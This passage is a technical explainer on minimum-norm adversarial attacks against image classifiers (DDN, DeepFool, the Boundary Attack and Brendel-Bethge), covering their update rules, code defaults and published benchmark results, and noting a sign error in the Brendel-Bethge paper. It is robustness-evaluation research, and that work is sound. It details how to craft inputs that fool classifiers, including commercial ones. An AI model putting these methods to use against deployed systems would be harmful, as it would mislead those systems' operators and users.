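A starting radius of 1 and 100 iterations give $\gamma$ > 0.0501, which the DDN paper rounds to 0.05. This is slightly too small, and the first iteration always raises the radius for an image that the model classifies correctly, but neither matters in practice because few images lie that close to a boundary. The rule would allow 0.017 for 300 iterations and 0.005 for 1,000, but the paper uses 0.05 throughout.

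The rule is more useful for catching problems in short runs. For 10 iterations, it requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.40, but an older version of Foolbox defaulted to 10 steps with a $\gamma$ of 0.05 and a starting radius of 1. Apart from the effects of clipping and any rounding, such a run can't test a radius below 0.66, which is about five times the median distance that Rony and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Using those defaults on CIFAR-10 would have made an ordinary model look much more robust than it was. Foolbox later increased the default to 100 steps.

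Even in a 100-iteration run, DDN spends part of the run adjusting the radius from its starting value. Shrinking it from 1 to 0.133, a typical distance for CIFAR-10, takes about 40 reductions, while growing it from 1 to 1.45, a typical distance for MNIST, takes eight increases. Pintor and colleagues tested DDN with five starting radii between 0.03 and 3, using either 200 or 1,000 iterations.

The step size follows a cosine schedule, which falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end:

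$$\alpha_k = 0.01 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.01)\left(1+\cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\right).$$

The step length starts at 1, falls to 0.86 after a quarter of the run, 0.51 after half and 0.15 after three quarters, and ends at 0.01. It affects only how much the perturbation's direction changes, because the rescaling afterwards sets the perturbation's size.

How far the perturbation turns depends on where each step starts, which Rony and colleagues describe in two ways. Their pseudocode adds each new step to the running sum of all earlier steps and uses the rescaled sum only as the next point to test. In their text and diagram, the step starts from the rescaled point itself. For example, halfway through a 100-iteration run, with a radius of 0.18 and a new gradient at right angles to the perturbation, a step of 0.51 from the rescaled point turns the perturbation by about 70 degrees. The running sum could by then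 be about 41 units long, and adding the same step to it would turn the perturbation by less than one degree.

The cosine schedule makes more sense with the version in the text. Early steps can replace the direction almost completely, and the last ones, with a step size of 0.01, change it by about three degrees at most. With a running sum, the direction would already be hard to change halfway through, and shrinking the steps would make it even harder. Pintor and colleagues' pseudocode for their own extension also replaces the stored perturbation with the projected one before the next step. Someone implementing DDN from the paper should probably do the same.

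Current software mostly keeps the original settings. The attack library advertorch uses the paper's defaults of 100 iterations, a $\gamma$ of 0.05, a starting radius of 1 and rounding to 256 levels. The usage example in Adversarial Library, a collection of attacks that Rony publishes, runs DDN for 300 steps. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_ddn*, a wrapper around that collection, starts from a radius of 8/255 and describes $\gamma$ as decaying along a cosine instead of staying fixed. A decaying $\gamma$ narrows the swings around the boundary but makes it harder to correct a radius that is still far off late in the run. Two evaluations that both report "DDN with 100 steps" may therefore have run somewhat different attacks.

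### DeepFool, the fast alternative

Rony and colleagues compared DDN with C&W and with DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016. DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current point. For each wrong class $j$, let $m_j$ be the true class's score minus that class's score. DeepFool estimates the distance to each class as $|m_j|/\|\nabla m_j\|_2$, picks the class $l$ with the smallest estimate, and moves by

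$$r = -\frac{m_l}{\|\nabla m_l\|_2^2}\,\nabla m_l .$$

If the classifier still labels the new point correctly, DeepFool computes new gradients there and repeats. In the two-pixel model, the first move is (0.08, 0.16), which lands exactly on the boundary. Implementations usually add a small overshoot to cross the boundary. For example, MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.deep_fool* has a default overshoot of 0.02 and allows 50 iterations. Lengthening the perturbation by 2% gives a distance of 0.182 and a margin of −0.08.

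So on a flat boundary, DeepFool does in one iteration what takes DDN dozens. It does less well when the boundary is curved, because each later step aims for the part of the boundary nearest to the current point, not to the original image, and the steps together can take an indirect path. DeepFool also stops as soon as the image is misclassified, so it never shortens a perturbation that is longer than necessary, as DDN does by reducing the norm.

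### What the original experiments found

Rony and colleagues tested the attacks on three models without defences, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images that the model classified correctly. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 models were small networks of the design Carlini and Wagner had used, with accuracies of 99.4% and 85.5%. The ImageNet model was Inception V3, a standard network for that dataset. DDN used the same settings on every dataset. C&W ran at full length, and DeepFool ran for at most 100 iterations.

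For untargeted attacks, they reported the following. The run times are for all 1,000 images on one graphics card, a GTX 1080 Ti:

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Median L2 | Gradients | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepFool | 75.4% | 2.291 | 98 | not given |
| | C&W | 100% | 1.412 | 54,007 | 857 s |
| | DDN, 100 iterations | 100% | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 s |
| | DDN, 300 iterations | 100% | 1.439 | 300 | 4.5 s |
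| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.150 | 25 | not given |
| | C&W | 100% | 0.145 | 36,009 | 1,793 s |
| | DDN, 100 iterations | 100% | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 s |
| | DDN, 300 iterations | 100% | 0.132 | 300 | 14 s |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.266 | 41 | not given |
| | C&W | 100% | 0.398 | 21,309 | 35.5 hours |
| | DDN, 100 iterations | 99.6% | 0.323 | 100 | 9.9 minutes |
| | DDN, 300 iterations | 100% | 0.321 | 300 | 30 minutes |

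(DeepFool needs a gradient for every class it considers, so its figures in the fourth column are probably iterations. Rony and colleagues left out its run time because their implementation attacked one image at a time on an ordinary processor.)

On MNIST, DDN needed about 1/540 as many gradients as C&W, and its median perturbation norm was within 3% of C&W's. On the other two datasets, DDN was faster and found smaller perturbations. Increasing its iterations from 100 to 1,000 lowered the median by only about 1% on each dataset.

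C&W was not designed for short runs. When Rony and colleagues limited it to 100 iterations, with settings tuned for each dataset, its best median was 1.64 on MNIST, 0.154 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. DDN's median was better on all three, by a factor of three on ImageNet. This is a fairer test of the algorithms than the full run.

On ImageNet, DeepFool's median perturbation was 17% smaller than DDN's, so for a typical image DDN had not found the smallest perturbation, even with 1,000 iterations. But DeepFool's mean was slightly larger, at 0.380 compared with 0.375 for DDN with 300 iterations. DeepFool must therefore have returned much larger perturbations than DDN on some of the harder images, and its mean excludes the 1.5% of images on which it failed.

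Rounding may explain part of DDN's larger median. Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to 256 levels in every iteration, but apparently not those of the other attacks. An image for Inception V3 has 268,203 values. A perturbation of 0.3 spread evenly over them would change each by about 0.15 of a level, and rounding would erase all of it. Real perturbations are uneven, so some changes survive, but DDN still had a harder problem to solve than an attack that can use any decimal value. On MNIST, the same calculation gives about 13 levels per pixel, so rounding hardly matters.

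On MNIST, using DeepFool alone makes the undefended model look much more robust than it is. At a perturbation size of 1.5, the model's robust accuracy appears to be 81.8% with DeepFool, 45.2% with DDN and 42.1% with C&W. Taking the smallest perturbation found by any of the three attacks for each image lowers it to 40.8%, with a median distance of 1.395. This is about 3% below the median for DDN with 1,000 iterations and 1% below C&W's, so on some images, each of these two slower attacks missed a smaller perturbation that another attack found.

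For targeted attacks, Rony and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes for every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image, and 100 randomly chosen classes for every ImageNet image. They gave the mean distance over all targets and the mean for the hardest target of each image:

| Dataset | Attack | Mean L2, all targets | Mean L2, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | C&W | 1.948 | 2.537 |
| | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.951 | 2.535 |
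| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 0.280 | 0.391 |
| | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 0.287 | 0.405 |
| ImageNet | C&W | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 0.844 | 1.224 |

DDN and C&W both succeeded every time. They perform equally well on MNIST, C&W is slightly better on CIFAR-10, and DDN is clearly better on ImageNet. However, the C&W figures for ImageNet come from Carlini and Wagner's paper, so the two attacks were probably not tested on the same images and targets.

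Rony and colleagues also write that 100 iterations are enough for DDN to beat C&W on ImageNet. Their numbers support this only for the hardest targets, where DDN's mean was 1.71 with a success rate of 99.5%. Over all targets, DDN's mean after 100 iterations was 1.03, compared with 0.96 for C&W. DDN needed 300 iterations to do better than C&W, with a mean of 0.90.

With 100 iterations and a single tuned constant, C&W reached the hardest target for only 31.7% of MNIST images and 66.2% of ImageNet images. DDN reached it for all MNIST images in the same number of iterations. DDN can keep raising its radius until the attack works, whereas a C&W run with too small a constant converges before reaching the boundary.

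### Why DDN is an L2 attack

DDN always rescales the perturbation to the full radius, enlarging it if necessary, whereas PGD only shrinks perturbations that exceed the budget. This works well in L2 because rescaling a perturbation gives the nearest point on the sphere. Rescaling changes only the perturbation's size, so the gradient alone determines its direction.

In other norms, the best perturbation usually has a different shape from the gradient, and rescaling the gradient can't produce that shape. In the two-pixel model, the gradient always points in the ratio 1:2, so a version of DDN that measured its radius in L1 would only try perturbations of the form $(t, 2t)$. It would reach the boundary at (0.08, 0.16), whose L1 size is 0.24. The L1 minimum is 0.2, reached by changing only the second pixel. In L-infinity, (0.08, 0.16) has size 0.16, while changing both pixels equally would need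 only 0.133. In both norms the result is 20% too large, and more iterations would not help.

A proper projection onto an L1 ball instead subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. Projecting (0.08, 0.16) onto a ball of size 0.2 gives (0.06, 0.14), so the smaller change loses a larger share. Three more gradient steps of length 0.1, each followed by a projection, lead to (0, 0.2), the right answer.

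Rescaling works even less well for L0, because multiplying a perturbation by any nonzero number doesn't change how many pixels it alters. An attack that has changed 50 pixels can't get down to 45 this way. Pintor and colleagues say rescaling is a problem especially for sparse norms, because it hinders the attack from exploring nearby perturbations and finding a good direction. Their extension of DDN replaces rescaling with a separate projection for each norm.

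## How does the Brendel-Bethge attack work?

BB grew out of the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They designed it for attackers who see only the predicted class, and so can't compute gradients or tell whether a small change has lowered the margin. The Boundary Attack therefore starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and makes it more like the original image by trial and error.

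For an untargeted attack, the starting image is random noise, which the attacker redraws until the model assigns it a class other than the original's. For a targeted attack, it is any image that the model puts in the target class. Each iteration then has three steps:

1. Take a small step in a random direction, and adjust the result so that its distance from the original doesn't change.
2. If the model still errs there, move a short way straight towards the original.
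3. Keep the new image if the model still errs on it. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.

On a flat boundary, about half of the random sideways steps would leave the image misclassified. The attack shortens its sideways steps if far fewer than half do, and lengthens them if about half or more do. It adjusts the length of its step towards the original image in a similar way, and has converged when that length shrinks to zero.

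This crude method worked well. On Carlini and Wagner's MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, its median L2 distances were about 1.68 and 0.13, compared with 1.31 and 0.15 for C&W (converted from squared distances per pixel value). Masking gradients doesn't stop it, because it doesn't use them. Defensive distillation raised its median distance by only 8% on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10, while the fast gradient sign method, a simple gradient attack, failed completely. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge also fooled two commercial models from Clarifai, using only the name of the brand or celebrity that each model returned.

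The drawback of the Boundary Attack is that it needs many forward passes, an average of 1.2 million per image on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. C&W needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes on the same network. Many of the Boundary Attack's passes probably test unhelpful guesses, because a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and a random direction in a space that large typically has only about 1/390 of its length along any one useful direction. BB also walks along the boundary, but it uses the gradient to choose each step.

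### Getting to the boundary

BB also needs a misclassified starting image, which can be noise, another image from the dataset or the output of a different attack. In their experiments, Brendel and colleagues used the image closest to the original in L2 distance that the model put in a different class, or in the target class for a targeted attack. The usage notes in *brendel bethge attack* recommend dataset images because the default noise search sometimes finds no misclassified input, and BB then fails.

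The attack then runs a binary search of up to ten steps to look for the boundary between the original and the starting image. Suppose the two-pixel model has margin $10(1 - z_1 - 2z_2)$, the original input is (0.2, 0.2), and the starting point is (1, 0.067), where the margin is −1.33. The midpoint, (0.6, 0.133), has a margin of 1.33, so the model classifies it correctly and the boundary must lie in the half nearer the starting point. The next test point, three quarters of the way to the starting point, is (0.8, 0.1), where the margin is zero and the search ends. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within about 0.1% of the distance between the two images.

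The search path depends on the norm. In Brendel's code (wielandbrendel, 2019, *BrendelBethge attacks*), the L2 version blends the two images, as above. The L-infinity version caps all changes at a common limit and varies that limit. The L1 version applies the L1 projection from the previous section and varies how much it subtracts.

The L0 version copies values from the starting image into the original, beginning with those that differ least. This order seems odd, because copying the values that differ most would usually reach the boundary with fewer changes, but the later steps can correct for it.

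### One step along the boundary

Call the original image $x$, the current point $\tilde{x}$ and the next step $s$. (The BB paper writes the step as $\delta$, which here stands for the whole perturbation.) Let $b$ be the gradient of the logit margin at $\tilde{x}$. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it describes the boundary's local orientation. BB chooses the step by solving

$$\min_{s} \|x - \tilde{x} - s\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \tilde{x} + s \le 1, \quad b^\top s = -m(\tilde{x}), \quad \|s\|_2 \le r .$$

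The new point should be as close as possible to the original image in the attacker's chosen norm. It must be a valid image, lie on the boundary as estimated from the gradient, and be no more than $r$ away from the current point. The ball of radius $r$ is the trust region, which BB measures in L2 even when it minimizes a different norm.

BB needs a trust region because it treats a curved boundary as flat. Suppose the margin is $1 - z_1^2 - z_2^2$, so that the boundary is an arc of a circle with radius 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of length $\ell$ along the tangent ends at a margin of $-\ell^2$. A step of 0.3 misses the boundary by 0.09 in margin, and a step of 0.1 misses it by 0.01. Shorter steps therefore make the flat approximation more accurate, but the attack needs more of them.

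In the 2019 code, $r$ is a learning rate multiplied by the number of pixel values and by their range. The default learning rate of 1 gives a radius of 784 for an MNIST image. No two valid MNIST images are more than 28 apart, so this radius does not limit the step. Foolbox now has a default of 0.001, which under the same rule gives a radius of 0.78 for MNIST and 3.1 for CIFAR-10. When progress stalls, the 2019 code occasionally halves the learning rate, and it stops once the rate falls below one millionth.

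For an untargeted attack, BB finds the highest-scoring wrong class again at every iteration, so the walk can switch from "dog" to "fox" if "fox" scores higher. For a targeted attack, Brendel and colleagues define the boundary by the true class's score minus the target's. But a third class could score higher than both, so the code instead subtracts the target's score from the highest score among all the other classes. This difference is zero only where the target ties for the highest score.

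### The missing minus sign

The boundary condition comes from a first-order expansion. For a short step, the margin at the new point is approximately

$$m(\tilde{x} + s) \approx m(\tilde{x}) + b^\top s .$$

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives $b^\top s = -m(\tilde{x})$. The BB paper calls the margin $\mathrm{adv}(\tilde{x})$ and prints the condition as $b^\top s = \mathrm{adv}(\tilde{x})$, without the minus sign. Both the preprint and the conference version contain this error.

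The two-pixel model shows why the sign matters. At (0.6, 0.3), the margin is −2 and the gradient is (−10, −20). With the correct sign, the shortest step to the boundary is (−0.04, −0.08), which leads to (0.56, 0.22), where the margin is zero. With the printed sign, the step is (0.04, 0.08), which leads to (0.64, 0.38), where the margin is −4. The printed sign would double the margin at every step, moving the search further into the wrong class.

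In the code, wielandbrendel correctly passes the solver the negative of the margin. The published results presumably also come from a correct implementation, since an attack with the wrong sign could hardly have done so well.

A smaller discrepancy is that the paper's trust region limits the squared length of the step to $r$, while the code limits the length itself. With $r$ = 0.3, the paper's version would allow steps of length up to 0.55. Anyone reimplementing BB from the paper needs to correct the sign and decide which meaning of $r$ to use.

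### Solving the L2 step by hand

Without the pixel bounds, the L2 problem has a simple solution. Let $d = x - \tilde{x}$ be the vector from the current point back to the original. Any step has a part perpendicular to the boundary and a part along it. The boundary condition fixes the perpendicular part:

$$s_\perp = -\frac{m(\tilde{x})}{\|b\|_2^2}\, b .$$

This has the same form as DeepFool's step. Only the part along the boundary is left to choose, and the best choice is to follow $d$ as far as the boundary permits. Removing the perpendicular component of $d$ leaves

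$$t = d - \frac{b^\top d}{\|b\|_2^2}\, b .$$

If $s_\perp + t$ fits inside the trust region, that is the answer. Otherwise BB shortens $t$ until it fits. The two parts are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the solution as

$$s = s_\perp + \tau\, t, \qquad \tau = \min\left(1, \frac{\sqrt{r^2 - \|s_\perp\|_2^2}}{\|t\|_2}\right).$$

If the boundary is further away than $r$, no step satisfies all the constraints. The code then moves as far towards the boundary as the trust region allows and tries again from there.

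In the two-pixel example, BB starts from (0.8, 0.1) with a trust radius of 0.3. The point is on the boundary, so $s_\perp$ is zero. The vector back to the original is $d$ = (−0.6, 0.1), and removing its perpendicular component leaves $t$ = (−0.52, 0.26). Its length of 0.581 exceeds the trust radius, so BB shortens it to 0.3 and takes the step (−0.268, 0.134). From the new point, the remaining distance along the boundary is 0.281, which fits inside the trust region.

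| Steps taken | Point | Margin | L2 distance to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.1) | 0 | 0.608 |
| 1 | (0.532, 0.234) | 0 | 0.333 |
| 2 | (0.28, 0.36) | 0 | 0.179 |

BB reaches the exact solution in two steps, while DDN took 47 iterations to come within 0.04% of it. However, this example favors BB because the boundary is perfectly straight, which makes BB's linear approximation of it exact.

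When the current point isn't on the boundary, a single step can both return to it and move closer to the original. From (0.6, 0.3), the part of the step perpendicular to the boundary is (−0.04, −0.08), with a length of 0.089. A trust radius of 0.3 leaves √(0.3² − 0.089²), or 0.286, for movement along the boundary. The step ends at about (0.304, 0.348), which is on the boundary and 0.181 from the original, down from 0.412.

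BB stops making progress when $t$ is zero, which happens when the path back to the original is perpendicular to the boundary. Like DDN, it can get stuck at a point that is closer to the original than its neighbours but may not be the closest overall. The Boundary Attack has the same problem. When Brendel, Rauber and Bethge ran it ten times on one image, the runs ended at two different minima, at similar distances from the original.

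The code adds two refinements, an overshoot and momentum. The overshoot keeps the search slightly on the misclassified side of the boundary. The code removes 90% of the margin if the model misclassifies the current point and 110% if the model classifies it correctly. In the two-pixel model, margins of −2 and 2 would both become −0.2. Momentum smooths the estimate of the boundary's direction. After the first iteration, the code combines 20% of the current gradient with 80% of the previous estimate.

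Brendel and colleagues describe the trust radius as BB's only hyperparameter. The overshoot and the momentum are also settings, but BB has no equivalent of C&W's constant.

They also argue that gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary, which BB follows throughout. This is plausible because the margin has to change sign there, while it may be almost flat around the original image. Reliable gradients aren't guaranteed, though, and the code stops if the gradient is practically zero.

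### Pixel bounds and the dual problem

Pixel bounds complicate the solution because clipping an image after the step can move it off the boundary. If the two-pixel margin is instead $10(2.5 - z_1 - 2z_2)$ and the original input is (0.2, 0.9), the nearest boundary point without the bounds is (0.3, 1.1), but a pixel can't exceed 1. Clipping gives (0.3, 1), where the margin is 2 and the model classifies the input correctly again. The nearest valid boundary point is (0.5, 1), because the first pixel must increase more when the second is limited to 1.

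A general-purpose solver could in principle handle all these constraints at once, but Brendel and colleagues found the two they considered, ECOS and SCS, too slow and too numerically unstable in high dimensions. Such a solver treats every pixel value as an unknown, and an ordinary ImageNet image has about 150,000 of them. BB also has to solve a new problem at every iteration, and Foolbox runs 1,000 iterations by default.

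They therefore solve the dual problem, which replaces two of the constraints with prices. One price, $\lambda$, applies to missing the boundary, and the other, $\mu$, applies to the squared length of the step. For L2, the quantity to minimize becomes

$$\|d - s\|_2^2 + \lambda\left(b^\top s + m(\tilde{x})\right) + \mu\left(\|s\|_2^2 - r^2\right).$$

Once the prices are fixed, the pixels no longer affect each other, because every term is a sum over pixels. The best change to pixel $i$ is

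$$s_i = \frac{2d_i - \lambda b_i}{2 + 2\mu},$$

clipped so that the pixel stays between 0 and 1. Clipping is now harmless, because for a single pixel the clipped value is the best valid one. What remains is to find the two prices at which the step meets the boundary condition and stays inside the trust region. There are two unknowns however large the image is, and testing a pair of prices takes one pass through the pixel values.

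In the first step of the two-pixel run, the Lagrange multipliers are $\lambda$ = 0.016 and $\mu$ = 0.94. Inserting them in the formula gives the step found by hand, (−0.268, 0.134). In the second step, $\mu$ is zero because the trust region no longer restricts the search.

As a shortcut, the L2 code computes the solution without pixel bounds, fixes every out-of-range pixel at its limit, and solves again for the others, up to 20 times. For the changed model above, suppose the current point is (0.9, 0.8) and the trust region is large. The first solution is (0.3, 1.1), so the code fixes the second pixel at 1. The boundary condition then requires the first pixel to be 0.5, which gives the right answer. Because the code never releases a pixel it has fixed, it may miss the exact optimum in more complicated cases.

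These solvers need no further passes through the model. Brendel and colleagues say that the extra optimization has little effect on BB's run time compared with standard gradient attacks such as PGD.

### The L1, L-infinity and L0 versions

All four versions of the attack share the gradient, the boundary condition and the trust region. They differ only in the distance that the subproblem minimizes, so each norm needs its own solver.

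For L1, the dual problem uses the absolute change instead of the squared change, so many pixels are best left at exactly their original values. A pixel changes only if its effect on the margin is large enough to justify the added L1 distance, which concentrates the perturbation on a few influential pixels. The code finds the two dual variables with BFGS-B, a standard method for optimizing smooth functions with bounded variables. It then adjusts one pixel, if it can, so that the step meets the boundary condition exactly.

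For L-infinity, the code runs a binary search on the largest allowed change. To test a limit of 0.4, for example, it restricts every pixel to within 0.4 of its original value and looks for the shortest step that reaches the estimated boundary within those ranges. If such a step exists and fits inside the trust region, the code lowers the limit. Otherwise, it raises the limit. About 20 rounds are enough.

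Both versions reach the right answer in the two-pixel example, starting from (0.8, 0.1) with a radius of 0.3:

| Norm | Size at the start | Size after each step | Final point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.7 | 0.366, 0.232, 0.2 | (0.2, 0.4) |
| L2 | 0.608 | 0.333, 0.179 | (0.28, 0.36) |
| L-infinity | 0.6 | 0.332, 0.133 | (0.333, 0.333) |

BB avoids the 20% excess that DDN's rescaling would leave in L1 and L-infinity, because the chosen norm determines where each step goes.

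The L0 version has the hardest subproblem, because the number of changed pixels changes in whole steps. The code first tries a greedy method that ignores the trust region. This method returns every pixel to its original value, then ranks the pixels by how much each could lower the margin if pushed to 0 or 1. It pushes them in that order until the estimated margin reaches zero, moving the last one only as far as necessary.

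In the two-pixel example, the margin at the original input is 4. Raising the first pixel to 1 would lower it by 8, and raising the second to 1 would lower it by 16. The greedy method therefore picks the second pixel, which only has to rise by 0.2, and ends at (0.2, 0.4) with one changed pixel. With a flat boundary and no trust region, no other choice can change fewer pixels.

This solution is 0.67 from (0.8, 0.1), so it lies outside a trust region of radius 0.3. The code then searches for the two Lagrange multipliers with Nelder-Mead, a method that compares function values and needs no gradients. The dual approach is only a heuristic here, because the L0 problem isn't convex and the best multipliers may not lead to the best step. The trust region contains a solution with one changed pixel, at (0.6, 0.2), but the search isn't guaranteed to find it.

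### What the original experiments found outside L2

In 2019, Brendel and colleagues tested BB on six models with 1,000 images each. Two were Mądry and colleagues' MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, which were trained on adversarial examples. The others were a defensively distilled MNIST network, Kolter and Wong's provably robust MNIST network, a 64-by-64 ImageNet model trained with a defence called logit pairing, and a ResNet-50 without any defence.

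Brendel and colleagues ran every attack five times per image and tried up to 96 combinations of settings for the competing attacks. The comparison shows how the attacks perform with extensive tuning, rather than in a single run with default settings. In L2, BB's median perturbation was at least as small as DDN's on all six models.

In L-infinity, Brendel and colleagues compared BB with PGD and AdamPGD, a PGD variant that uses the Adam optimizer. Because these two attacks work within a fixed budget, the researchers counted how many of the distances BB found were within the same budget. The table gives the accuracy remaining after BB and after the better of the two PGD attacks. For targeted attacks, this is the share of images that the attack failed to move into the target class.

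| Model | Untargeted budget | Best PGD | BB | Targeted budget | Best PGD | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 0.33 | 53.4% | 49.1% | 0.35 | 59.8% | 56.0% |
| Kolter-Wong, MNIST | 0.15 | 72.5% | 69.5% | 0.2 | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| Distilled, MNIST | 0.1 | 31.3% | 31.2% | 0.15 | 52.3% | 50.5% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.06 | 39.7% | 37.6% |
| Logit pairing | 0.0015 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
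| ResNet-50 | 0.0006 | 50.2% | 37.0% | 0.002 | 44.1% | 37.0% |

BB did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which is impressive because PGD was designed for a fixed budget. Its advantage varies a lot. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, BB fooled 43 more images than AdamPGD. There was no real difference in the untargeted comparisons on their CIFAR-10 model and on the distilled network, where BB led by one image out of 1,000.

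The exception is the targeted attack on the logit-pairing model, where AdamPGD failed on 0.6% of images and BB failed on 0.9%, a difference of three images. Brendel and colleagues had meant to choose budgets at which attacks would fail on about half the images, but at 0.04 almost every attack on this model succeeded, so the test could hardly separate them.

BB's two largest untargeted leads, 13.2 points on ResNet-50 and 10.8 on logit pairing, came at budgets of 0.0006 and 0.0015, or about 0.15 and 0.38 of one level in an 8-bit image. Rounding to 8 bits would remove such perturbations, so the adversarial images could not be saved in an ordinary image file. The results are still good evidence that BB is the better optimizer at very small distances.

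In L1 and L0, BB's lead was much larger. Brendel and colleagues gave the medians as averages per pixel value. Multiplying by the number of values in each image gives the usual norms, shown here for untargeted attacks:

| Model | L1, EAD | L1, BB | L0, saliency map | L0, BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 15.1 | 3.0 | 179 | 56 |
| Kolter-Wong, MNIST | 18.4 | 5.5 | 116 | 49 |
| Distilled, MNIST | 6.0 | 5.5 | 65 | 6 |
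| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 107 | 7 |
| Logit pairing | 1.6 | 1.0 | 80 | 3 |

(They gave no L1 or L0 results for ResNet-50.)

EAD, the strongest rival L1 attack, is a version of C&W that penalizes a mixture of the L1 and squared L2 norms. The BB paper reports that BB beats EAD by up to a factor of six, but the largest factors in its results are 5.1 for untargeted attacks and 7.3 for targeted ones, both on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues. Some of this gap may arise because EAD doesn't minimize L1 alone, although Brendel and colleagues chose its settings to bring it close to doing so. On the distilled network, the untargeted gap was only 10%.

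The L0 results for that network are the most striking. Defensive distillation's developers had claimed 99.06% accuracy against changes to as many as 112 pixels, but BB needed to change six or fewer for half of the images. This wasn't a surprise, because Carlini and Wagner had already broken the defence in 2016.

The saliency map attack, which repeatedly changes the pixels that seem most influential, dates from 2016 and was a weak baseline. SparseFool, an adaptation of DeepFool for sparse changes, did even worse in L0. Brendel and colleagues didn't test the L0 version of C&W, which had beaten the best existing attacks three years earlier. Their experiments therefore show that BB was much better than the two L0 attacks they tested it against, but not that it was the best available in 2019.

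*PDPGD* (2021), which introduced a competing minimum-norm attack, cites BB as an example of a method that produces "sub-optimal results".

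## Which of the two finds smaller perturbations, and at what cost?

DDN minimizes only the L2 norm, so a direct comparison with BB has to use L2. Brendel and colleagues compared the two this way in 2019, as did Pintor and colleagues in 2021. With several runs of each attack per image, BB usually had the smaller median perturbation. But its median was often only 1% to 4% smaller, and on one model it was twice DDN's. In the 2021 study, DDN took less time per query on every model and needed fewer queries on most.

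Both studies were run by researchers presenting a new attack of their own. Brendel and colleagues had just invented BB, while Pintor and colleagues were introducing FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm), their extension of DDN. Wieland Brendel was also one of the four authors of the FMN study. But BB and DDN were both competitors to FMN, so Pintor and colleagues' 2021 study is probably the fairer guide to how the two compare.

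### The 2019 comparison

Brendel and colleagues used the same models, number of images and five repeats per setting as in their tests of the other norms. With eight settings for BB, this gave 40 runs per image, from which they could keep the smallest perturbation. Repeats can help BB because parts of its code are random, such as when the learning rate is halved. DDN has no randomness, so repeating it with the same settings gives the same result.

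These are the median L2 distances:

| Model | BB, untargeted | DDN, untargeted | BB, targeted | DDN, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.70 | 2.22 |
| Kolter-Wong, MNIST | 1.62 | 1.95 | 2.31 | 2.89 |
| Distilled, MNIST | 1.07 | 1.07 | 2.05 | 2.09 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Logit pairing | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

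BB has the smaller median perturbation in 11 of the 12 comparisons and ties in the other. On the distilled network and the CIFAR-10 model, the two attacks' medians are within 3% of each other. On the other two MNIST models, DDN's medians are 20% to 38% larger than BB's, and on ResNet-50 they are 60% larger for targeted attacks and 85% larger for untargeted ones.

The results for the two ImageNet models, logit pairing and ResNet-50, call for some caution. C&W's untargeted medians on these models were 0.10 and 0.14, also well below DDN's, whereas Rony and colleagues had found DDN ahead of C&W on ImageNet. If the DDN runs in this study rounded to 256 levels, as Rony and colleagues' did, that might explain part of DDN's poor results. The 2021 study compares BB and DDN only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it can't resolve the question.

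Rounding doesn't explain the gap on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, because it hardly affects perturbations of this size on MNIST.

### The 2021 comparison

Pintor and colleagues attacked seven models, again with 1,000 images per dataset. Two were the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models of Mądry and colleagues, and two were models that Rony and colleagues trained on adversarial examples in L2. The others were an undefended MNIST network, a CIFAR-10 model that Carmon and colleagues trained partly on unlabelled images, and an MNIST network trained with interval bounds. Interval-bound training calculates how far each logit could move if every pixel changed by up to a set amount, and adjusts the network to stay correct in the worst case.

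They tuned the attacks separately for each image. For DDN, they tried five starting radii with both 200 and 1,000 iterations, for a total of ten runs. For BB, they tried four trust-region settings from three starting images each, for a total of 12 runs of 1,000 steps. They picked BB's starting images at random from other classes, or from the target class, whereas Brendel and colleagues had used the nearest suitable image. For each image, they kept the smallest perturbation each attack found.

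In these medians, a failed attack counts as an infinite distance:

| Model | BB, untargeted | DDN, untargeted | BB, targeted | DDN, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, MNIST | 1.43 | 1.46 | 2.27 | 2.29 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 1.34 | 1.71 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Rony, MNIST | 2.61 | 2.56 | 3.23 | 3.27 |
| Interval bounds, MNIST | 1.61 | 0.79 | 1.79 | 1.33 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
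| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| Rony, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.38 | 1.39 |

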